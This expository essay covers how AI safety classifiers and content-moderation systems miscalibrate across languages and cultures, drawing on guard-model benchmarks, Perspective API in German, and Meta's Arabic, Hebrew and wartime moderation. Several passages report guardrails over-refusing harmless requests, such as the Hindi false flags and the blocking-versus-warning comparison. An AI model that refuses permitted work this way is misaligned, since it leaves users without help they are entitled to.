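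A model trained for one place may also miss other kinds of local content. LionGuard 2 covers Singapore's languages and categories of harm, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that it beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. But it scored 32.1 on the English requests about Singapore in SEA-SafeguardBench, below Llama Guard 3's 44.4. Its training data came from chats between people, which have about as little in common with requests for misleading newsletters as the tweets had with the prompts in ToxicChat.

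### One standard or several

The strongest reason for a common standard is equal protection. Fasching and Lelkes argue that moderation looks arbitrary when identical content gets different verdicts, and that some groups end up more exposed to hate than others. A common rule is also easier for users to learn and for outsiders to check. Local standards may serve the majority at the expense of everyone else. A guard that followed the label on the Buddhism example would stop a member of a religious minority in Myanmar from arguing that people may criticise the majority's religion. A government could also demand that a guard treat criticism of its ministers as harmful.

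Supporters of local standards can point out that the common standard often reflects the people who wrote the policy and labelled the data, many of them in the United States. A guard that flags friendly greetings in African American English already imposes one community's norms on another. Laws differ too. Insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, while criticising it is legal but seems inappropriate to some people. A moderator who doesn't know the difference could expose users to prosecution or suppress legal speech.

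The evidence supports a common rule for severe harms and written local policies for the rest. On SEA-SafeguardBench, native annotators mostly agreed about which cultural texts were clearly safe or harmful, and existing guards did nearly as well on those texts as on general ones. A written local policy is easier to challenge than a norm implicit in training labels. But national policies wouldn't settle the sensitive cases, because people within one country disagree about them.

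A guardrail can warn the chatbot about those cases instead of blocking them. Tasawong and colleagues compared the two approaches on prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged. With Gemma 3 as the chatbot, blocking raised the share of safe replies from 91.5% to 96.8% but cut the share of prompts answered from 79.2% to 61.8%. With warnings, 94.7% of replies were safe and 69.3% of prompts were answered. Guard models, including Llama Guard 3 itself, and a general language model rated the safety of the replies, so the safety figures may be too high. Still, a warning is less harmful than a block when the guard wrongly flags a harmless request.

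## Why a threshold set in one place fails in another

A guardrail warns or blocks only when a score exceeds the threshold. Operators often keep the threshold that comes with the model, such as 0.7 for Perspective API or 0.5 for most guard models. This can fail in a new setting because the classifier ranks the texts wrongly, or because it ranks them well but gives them all higher or lower scores than before.

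Suppose that on the source platform, harmful texts score about 0.9 and harmless ones about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. On one new platform, harmful texts score about 0.4 and harmless ones about 0.1. The classifier now flags nothing, but a threshold of 0.25 would make it as accurate as before. On another platform, harmful and harmless texts both score anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, so no threshold can separate them.

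### What a score of 0.8 should mean

A classifier is calibrated if its scores are true probabilities: 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be harmful, and 10% of those it scores at 0.1. A calibrated classifier may still fail to rank harmful texts above harmless ones. If 5% of a forum's posts are harmful, a classifier that scores every post at 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the harmful posts from the rest. A classifier can also rank posts perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example if it scores every harmful post at 0.02 and every harmless one at 0.01.

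In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 sets of prompts and replies. They sorted each model's verdicts into 15 bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. The average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each band, is the expected calibration error. Even the best model for prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4%. Llama Guard's error ranged from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset to 68.1% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, so it must have been confident about many wrong verdicts there.

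Some of this error does not come from transfer. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, yet its error on that dataset's test prompts was 19.7%. A default threshold can therefore be wrong even before the model is used in a new setting.

### When harmful texts are rarer

A classifier may need a new threshold even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 texts.

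| Share harmful | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 639 | 186 | 77% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

A developer who tests on a balanced dataset gets the result in the first row, while an operator whose users rarely misbehave gets the result in the last. To reach 98% precision for the operator without losing recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 harmless texts, instead of one in 50.

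Real services probably differ in how much harmful text they receive, though the available figures are rough. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1.3% of user messages on Perplexity, 4.0% on Grok and 2.9% overall. The rate for the older WildChat conversations was 6.05%. If the flagged rates were the true rates of harmful messages, the classifier in the table would have a precision of 37% on Perplexity and 65% on Grok.

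But these rates are only the shares of messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged a larger share of user messages on Claude (5.6%) than on any other service, while OpenAI's tool flagged only 2.7% there. The true rates could be several times higher. On ToxicChat, the precision and recall of OpenAI's 2023 tool imply that it flagged only about 1% of prompts, although human annotators found 7.1% toxic. People may also avoid sharing their most embarrassing conversations.

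If an operator knows the true rate, Bayes' rule gives a correction. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Write o_S for the odds that a text with a certain score is harmful in the source, o_T for the odds in the target, and π_S and π_T for the shares of harmful texts. Then

o_T = o_S × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] ÷ [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

A text that scores 0.8 in a source where half the texts are harmful has 4 to 1 odds of being harmful. In a target where 1% of texts are harmful, the formula divides these odds by 99, which leaves a probability of about 4%. To block only texts that are more likely harmful than not, an operator would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

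The correction requires calibrated source scores and a pure prior shift. If the mix of texts changes but a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of harm, applying the correction would make the score wrong.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated the effect of choosing the wrong assumption. One method assumes a pure prior shift and picks the share of harmful texts that best explains the scores in the target data. When the simulated data broke this assumption and the classifier was weak, the method estimated a share of 98% when the true share was 33%. The opposite mistake, assuming during a real prior shift that a given score still implies the same probability of harm, gave an estimate of 24% when the true share was 60%. With a strong classifier, the two mistakes caused errors of only 3 and 7 percentage points.

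The choice of assumption also affected Wu and Resnick's results on real comments. They used Perspective API to estimate the share of toxic comments about news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. For late 2022, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under one assumption and more toxic under the other. An operator who has only unlabelled texts from the target can't be sure which assumption to make.

### Scores that are too low

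If harmful texts become rarer and nothing else changes, the best threshold goes up. Yet on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, Perspective API needed a threshold much lower than the recommended 0.7, at which it caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts. In a trial sample of 720 prompts, Lin and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.037 missed only 1 of 48 toxic ones. The low share of toxic prompts can't explain this, since it would call for a higher threshold. More likely causes are the polite wording of many toxic prompts and the different labelling rules.

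Perspective also scored some non-toxic prompts higher than toxic ones. About 39% of the trial prompts, roughly 283, scored above the low cut-off, but only 47 of those were toxic. If a guardrail used this threshold, about five of every six prompts it blocked would be non-toxic. Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well, and used the low cut-off only to reduce labelling.

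Guard models can also need a lower threshold. On SEA-SafeguardBench, the benchmark for Southeast Asia, Tasawong and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for three models. F1 peaked near 0.1 for both Llama Guard 3 and the larger ShieldGemma model, well below the usual 0.5. Harmful prompts are common in this benchmark, making up 58% of the general prompts and just under half of all prompts.

Even a calibrated classifier reaches its best F1 at a threshold below 0.5, so an F1 peak at a low threshold does not by itself prove that the scores are too low. F1 is twice the number of harmful texts flagged, divided by the number of texts flagged plus the number of harmful texts. Flagging one more text that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for calibrated scores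 is therefore half the best F1, so a threshold of 0.1 would be best only if the best F1 were 0.2.

Llama Guard 3 does far better, with an average F1 of 0.79 on the general prompts at its normal setting. If its scores were calibrated, its best threshold there would be about 0.4. If F1 peaks at a threshold near 0.1 on these prompts too, a text it scores at 0.1 has roughly a 40% chance of being harmful. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most guard models are more likely to miss harmful texts than to flag harmless ones. Tasawong and colleagues varied the threshold only on their own benchmark, so their results don't show how much of the problem existed before the transfer.

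The third model, Gemma 3, had nearly the same F1 at all thresholds and flagged too much at most of them, so an operator can do little to adjust it. Three models also often gave the "sensitive" texts scores near 0 or 1, so an operator couldn't use mid-range scores to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

Results for individual languages show both kinds of failure. The table compares two systems on the general prompts, which are the same in every language. Unlike F1 and recall, AUPRC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold. A random ranking would score about 58. The recall figures are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

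| System | Language | Recall | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | English | 54 | 68 | 88 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Tamil | 12 | 21 | 71 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Burmese | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | English | 30 | 45 | 83 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | Burmese | 4 | 8 | 74 |

OpenAI's service caught no harmful prompts in Burmese and ranked prompts there no better than chance, so a lower threshold would flag harmless prompts at the same rate as harmful ones. In Tamil its ranking was worse than in English but still useful, so a lower threshold would recover some of the lost recall. ShieldGemma's F1 in Burmese was also very low, at 8, but its AUPRC of 74 shows that much of the problem is the threshold.

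### Scores that are too high: Perspective API in German

Nogara and colleagues found the opposite problem in German. They scored 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with Perspective API, translated them into English with Argos Translate, and scored the translations. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the English versions.

With a fixed threshold, such a difference leads to many more removals. On a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator using the recommended threshold of 0.7 would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The median increase over all thresholds was about 430%, which Nogara and colleagues describe as four times as many tweets. (Taken literally, an increase of 430% means more than five times as many.)

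The translation program may have softened the tweets, for example by leaving out swear words or replacing slang with polite phrases. To check this, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into English. The median difference between the original and the translation was close to zero for Italian, compared with 0.085 for German. This makes general softening unlikely, but the program might handle German slang worse than Italian slang.

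A second check is more convincing because the team translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher, but if translation made tweets milder, it should have lowered the German scores too. The paper describes this result as similar to the first but gives no figures. The German versions of random Wikipedia articles also scored higher than the English ones, and softened insults are an unlikely explanation because encyclopaedia summaries contain few insults.

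The tweets had no human labels, so the study can't establish which language's scores were right. Other comparisons suggest that German was the exception. In a separate random sample, tweets from German-speaking countries had a median score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. Neither German letters such as "ä" and "ö" nor particular words explained the difference.

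A higher threshold for German would prevent many of the extra removals, but no threshold can separate a harmless tweet from an abusive one with the same score. More than 10% of the German scores were one of just ten values, identical to eight decimal places. The study can't show how often harmless and abusive tweets shared a score, because that would require human labels.

### Recalibrating with local labels

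The usual repair is to label some texts from the target and learn what each score means there. An operator can divide the scores into bands and calculate the share of harmful texts in each. A smoother method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(ws + b))

where s is the score and the labelled texts determine w and b. If 40% of the texts that score 0.1 turn out to be harmful, the curve should turn 0.1 into about 0.4. The operator can then choose a threshold according to how much harm a missed text or a false alarm would do.

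Temperature scaling is simpler but less suited to this problem. It divides the model's internal scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. But a text below 0.5 stays below it, so the method doesn't catch any more harmful texts at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues used temperature scaling to test how much local labels improve calibration. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard's calibration error was 28.6%. Setting the temperature with 450 labelled prompts from another dataset reduced the error to 26.0%, while using 100 labelled prompts from WildGuardMix reduced it to 19.9%. When Llama Guard 3 classified replies, the outside labels raised the error from 11.1% to 13.0%, and 100 local labels lowered it to 8.6%. The small local sample therefore helped more than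 the larger outside one, although an error of 19.9% is still high.

The team also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration measures the model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on an empty message and corrects for it. This slightly lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six models, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration bases its correction on the model's average verdict on unlabelled texts from the target. This raised the error on prompts for all six models. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the share of harmful texts skewed the correction.

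An operator needs more labels to estimate recall than to estimate precision. Labelling 100 random flagged texts will usually give an estimate of precision within 10 percentage points of the true value. To estimate recall, the operator also has to find harmful texts that the classifier missed. If 1% of texts are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten harmful texts. Taking more texts from the score ranges that rarely occur helps, as long as the operator corrects for the uneven sampling when estimating precision and recall.

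Wu and Resnick sampled about 1,150 comments in this way from each of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and had five people label each comment. On all three platforms, fewer than half of the comments that Perspective API scored at 0.5 were toxic, but the share was higher on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter. They therefore fitted a separate curve for each platform.

Wu and Resnick also found that Perspective's scores for many comments dropped sharply in May 2022, when Jigsaw evidently changed the model. A site that kept its old threshold would have started letting more abuse through, even if its users behaved as before. The researchers could fit new curves without new labels by rescoring the same comments. An operator who keeps the labelled sample can do this after every update, as long as the language on the platform hasn't changed too much.

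Recalibration can't fix a bad ranking. Platt scaling normally keeps texts in the same order, so the available trade-offs between precision and recall stay the same. The best it could do for OpenAI's service on the Burmese prompts is to give every prompt a score near 0.58, the share of harmful prompts in the test. Those scores would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide what to block. Separate curves for German and English could improve the ranking of a mixed collection by lowering the inflated German scores, but they wouldn't change the order within each language.

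A threshold chosen from a local curve also cannot separate a friendly insult from a real one if the classifier gives both the same score. The labelled sample will at least reveal such problems, because no threshold will give acceptable precision and recall.

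## What happens when one guardrail serves the whole world

A global platform's guardrail may wrongly remove harmless text mostly in one language and miss harmful text mostly in another. Wrongful removal hurts the person who wrote the post, while missed abuse hurts the people it attacks, who may not use the platform. The best-documented cases involve Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because its internal documents leaked in 2021 and it later paid for an outside review of its work in Arabic and Hebrew.

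### A bad filter or no filter

*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, draws on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. It gives examples of Facebook flagging harmless posts and missing harmful ones. In Gaza and Syria, Facebook flagged harmless Arabic posts by journalists and activists as terrorist content. It could also remove posts that satirised or criticised a group on its list of dangerous organisations. In India, moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group, because Facebook lacked staff and filters that understood Hindi and Bengali. In Afghanistan, Facebook had no list of local slurs, so it couldn't build a filter for the worst abuse.

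In these examples, the wrongful removals happened where Facebook had a filter that worked badly, and much of the missed abuse happened where it had no filter. Adding a poor classifier for a new language could therefore replace missed abuse with wrongful removals.

The most quoted number from the leak is 77%. According to MPR News, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital rights group EFF, attributes the same figure to Meta's algorithms. The figure probably means that 77% of the posts removed as terrorist content were harmless. It can't mean that Facebook removed 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, since few would have been left.

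Because terrorist content is rare, even a fairly accurate filter could produce such a figure. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts praise terrorism, and a filter catches 80 of them but also flags 268 harmless posts. About 77% of the posts it flags are then harmless, even though it flags fewer than 3 in 1,000 harmless posts overall. Neither account gives the equivalent figure for English, which would be needed to tell whether Arabic speakers were worse off than others.

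Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The error rate across all Arabic removals was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they did nothing wrong. But many users who lose a harmless post never appeal, so the number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

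During the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that their posts were disappearing. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent investigation. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

BSR found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. But both errors occurred in both languages. Meta also left up incitement against Israelis and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

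BSR suggests two reasons why the Arabic classifiers probably did worse on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. The dialect is less common, so the training data probably contained fewer examples of it. The training labels also came from human reviewers, some of whom didn't know the dialect or its context, so a classifier could learn their misunderstandings along with the policy. Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand what they read, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. If reviewers' misunderstandings did contribute to the errors, more training data labelled by the same reviewers would not have fixed the problem. But BSR presented this explanation as something for Meta to investigate and published no error rates by dialect.

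Some of the difference came from policy and human error rather than classifiers. US law restricts support for designated terrorist organisations, and Meta's policy reflects this. Hamas governed Gaza and the policy had no exception for praising it as a government, so ordinary political posts by Palestinians were more likely to break the rules. Instagram also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for the mosque in Jerusalem, after a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

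The mistakes also had lasting effects. A removal usually adds a strike to the user's account, and strikes can make the account harder to find or its posts less visible. Strikes from wrongful removals stayed in place unless the user appealed. During the crisis, the number of cases to review rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

BSR acknowledges that the comparison between the languages is limited because Meta had no data on how common violations were in each country. If Arabic speakers posted more about armed groups during the fighting, an equally accurate classifier would still have made more mistakes per user in Arabic. Meta also had no measure of missed violations, so the finding about Hebrew is based on internal material and interviews. BSR found no intentional bias, but it found that Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinian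 and Arabic-speaking users differently.

Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of the review's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, a new system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritised each post for the moderators most likely to understand its dialect. This addresses a plausible cause of the errors and could also improve the labels for future classifiers. Meta expects fewer mistakes but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

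Meta dropped a recommendation to track how much hateful content attacks particular groups, citing limited resources. It therefore can't easily tell whether its systems miss more antisemitic posts or more anti-Muslim ones. It also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for a removal in the few areas where it doesn't already do so.

Meta says it built a Hebrew classifier after the review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors comments with the Palestinian flag emoji on Instagram*. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh replied that violent incitement in Hebrew was still rampant. In October 2023, Schechner, Horwitz and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*) that Meta's tools sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. A classifier for a language evidently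 doesn't guarantee that its speakers are protected.

### Lower thresholds in wartime

The same story describes how Meta changed its thresholds after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Instagram normally hid a comment as hostile only if the system was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. Meta first cut that threshold to 40% in a large part of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Senator Warren's office recounted the Journal's figures in a December letter to Meta's chief executive. The thresholds depended on where a comment came from, not its language, but a rule for the Palestinian territories mostly affects people who write in Arabic.

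Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson justified the lower figure by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. More violations can justify a lower threshold, as the previous section explained. But by the same formula, the odds of a violation would have to rise twelvefold for a score of 25% to mean what 80% had meant before. Meta may instead have decided that in a war, missing a call to violence is worse than hiding several harmless comments. That is a reasonable argument in a short emergency, but the lower threshold makes Palestinians bear most of the extra mistakes. If the classifier also overrated hostility in Palestinian Arabic, as the earlier review gave reason to suspect, the lower threshold would have multiplied those mistakes.

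Meta also told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds for graphic violence on content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The thresholds were still below their earlier levels on 11 December, more than two months after the attack.

A removal from this period shows how an automated appeal can leave a classifier's mistake in place. In November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and Meta's automated systems removed it. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had rated the video as highly likely to break the rules. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Board took up the case.

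The classifiers' high confidence suggests that the video might have been removed even under the old, higher threshold. The appeal was the bigger fault, because a classifier that reviews appeals against its own decisions will usually repeat its mistakes, and the most confident ones are the hardest to correct. The policy also allowed graphic images that raise awareness of abuses, but the Board found that Meta's systems didn't seem able to apply a warning screen in such cases.

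Outside groups documented many more complaints. 7amleh counted over 200 cases of alleged censorship by Meta in the three weeks after the attack, according to Senator Warren's office. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) describes the censorship of Palestinian content as systemic. These collections are good evidence that wrongful removals happened, but they can't show how often, because people send in the cases they notice and resent.

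### Four languages with little training data

Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook in 2021, so less common languages may well get less attention. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, spent 18 months studying the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and compared the results of interviews with social media users, digital rights advocates and others (CDT, 2025). All four count as low-resource languages because developers have little data for training accurate models. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) reports that about 100 million people speak Maghrebi Arabic, a group of North African dialects.

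For its Maghrebi study, CDT used interviews, focus groups and online surveys, and found that many companies take a global approach to moderation. CDT also found inconsistencies, bias and mistakes in the labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. According to York and McSherry's summary, this was partly because companies hired few annotators who spoke the languages, and partly because the languages keep changing.

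Treating Arabic as one language can hurt people across the Arabic-speaking world. According to MPR News, most of Facebook's Arabic moderators were Moroccans, who struggled with the roughly 30 dialects they had to review. A Moroccan moderator might misread a Palestinian post, and a classifier trained mainly on other dialects might misclassify a Moroccan one. Sorting posts by dialect should help the moderators, but fixing the classifier also requires training data and a test for each dialect.

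Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. Besides the scarcity of data, *Think Outside the Data* describes systemic problems in how companies build these tools. Such interviews help explain why classifiers fail, but only the platform has the data to measure how many posts it wrongly removes in Tamil compared with English.

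Moderators sometimes resort to Google Translate when nobody on their team speaks the language of a post. In an experiment described in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Mandarin speakers read problematic Facebook content in the original Mandarin, while English speakers read automated translations. The two groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the content. The experiment can't show that the translations caused the whole difference, because the groups may also differ in what they consider harmful. Adding a third group of bilingual readers, each seeing some posts in the original and others in translation, would help separate the two explanations. Either one is a problem for a platform, because the reviewer would judge a post differently from the people it was written for.

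### Why an average can't settle the question

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation on Facebook and Instagram. In May, it announced 8,000 job cuts, some in the teams responsible for safety. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that people in the Global South will suffer most, because moderation failures there have previously turned online abuse into offline persecution.

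In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that layoffs had shrunk some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an employee who said that even people with contacts inside Meta now struggle to get a complicated case corrected.

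Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right. An overall error rate E is a weighted average,

E = Σ_L w_L e_L

where w_L is the share of decisions in language L and e_L is the error rate there. A language with 1% of the decisions can move the overall rate by at most one percentage point, even if the system gets every decision in it wrong.

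In an example with invented numbers, human reviewers are wrong 5% of the time in every language, and the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall.

| | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 95,000 | 4,750 (5%) | 3,350 (3.5%) |
| One smaller language | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 4,350 (4.4%) |

Speakers of the smaller language now face four times as many mistakes, even though the average error rate has improved. But where the human reviewers didn't understand the dialect, a modern language model might be a great improvement, and the average would hide that too. The employees' testimony can't settle the question either, because staff mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, and some may resent a system that is replacing their colleagues. Only separate error rates could show who is right about each language.

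Even within one language, Meta's figures don't show how often the AI makes mistakes. They are relative, so "13% fewer mistakes" could mean a fall from 5% to 4.4% or from 40% to 35%. They also depend on who decided the correct answers in the tests. If those people misread a dialect the same way the AI does, the test would count a wrongful removal as correct.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes twice as many decisions, total mistakes rise by 74%. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise fits the employees' account, but it could also come from political events or more people reporting to the group, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

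### Chatbots make the same errors in private

When a chatbot's guardrail blocks a harmless question in Hindi, no public post disappears, so groups like 7amleh have little evidence to collect. The user may rephrase the question or give up, and most chatbots don't offer a formal appeal for each refusal. Requests that the guardrail should have blocked but didn't are just as hard to see from outside, unless someone publishes the conversation.

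The Oversight Board has begun to look beyond social media, and in July 2026 it warned that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026). The best evidence of differences between languages still comes from benchmarks. On one benchmark, HaloGuard wrongly flagged far more harmless prompts in Hindi than in English. These results don't show how often ordinary users meet such errors, because benchmark prompts are much closer to the borderline than most real questions.

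A developer could publish the missing figures in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. The card would have to list results for both harmful and harmless requests in each language to show both kinds of error. Averages would cause the same problem as at Meta, because a high score across ten languages can hide one in which the guardrail hardly works.

### What platforms have to publish

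Platforms have long published impressive numbers that are little help in judging how well their tools work in a particular language. Facebook once said that its tools detected 94.5% of hate speech before any user reported it. The Middle East Institute points out that the company gave no success rates for individual languages, although it had hate speech classifiers in more than 40.

The 94.5% figure also covers only the posts Meta acted on, not all the hate speech on the platform, so it leaves out posts that neither the tools nor users caught. Suppose a language has 10,000 hateful posts. If the tools find 945 and users report another 55, the rate is 94.5%, even though 9,000 posts stay up. The rate would also rise if users stopped reporting posts because their reports never led to action.

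The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more detailed disclosure than Meta's 13% figure provides. Article 15 makes online services, apart from small ones, publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by the official languages of the member states and to report how many moderators they have for each language.

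The Act doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy, and the method can change the result considerably. If a platform counted only the removals it later reversed as errors, it would appear most accurate in languages whose speakers rarely appeal. This count would also miss harmful posts that stayed up, which the platform could estimate only by labelling unflagged posts in each language.

The choice of languages is also a poor guide to who needs protection. The EU's official languages include Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua, although people in Europe post in many of them. Figures for Portuguese or Spanish posts in Europe may be of little use for Brazil or Peru, where slang and political disputes differ. The rule applies to platforms that distribute users' posts to the public, so a chatbot company doesn't have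 to publish such figures for private conversations.

York and McSherry recommend that companies regularly check their automated systems for bias, especially in low-resource languages and conflict zones, and that humans decide appeals. These checks could cover the languages that the EU's rule leaves out. York and McSherry also ask lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate moderation. Strict deadlines for removing illegal posts could have that effect, and a platform with no Tamil-speaking moderators would then have to rely on whatever classifier it had.

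### Can language models help the languages that classifiers missed?

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a consultation on these questions, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It had welcomed Meta's plans in March partly because large language models might improve moderation in low-resource languages, explain decisions better and spare human reviewers some of the most disturbing material. Its concerns were bias, invented claims, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and how the systems would behave in a crisis.

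Language models could plausibly improve moderation in low-resource languages, since they need fewer labelled examples than older classifiers and can take a written policy as input. They would help most in places where Facebook previously had no filter. But their explanations can be fluent and convincing even when they are wrong, so a user who receives a detailed explanation in Kiswahili may believe that the system interpreted the post correctly when it didn't.

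The Board asked for research on moderation in low-resource languages, and for advice on appeals, when to send a case to a human, and how to test and audit these systems. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that fights online antisemitism, responded with examples of hate that a model could miss. One Instagram video showed Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews" in English, but the pun disappears in most translations, so a model that interprets the emoji literally could miss the reference to Jews in a post in any other language.

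The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to use what it learned in guidance for the whole industry. This access makes it better placed than most outsiders to ask for results in each language. The Board has also called for independent oversight during the change and for enough data to judge how well the systems perform.
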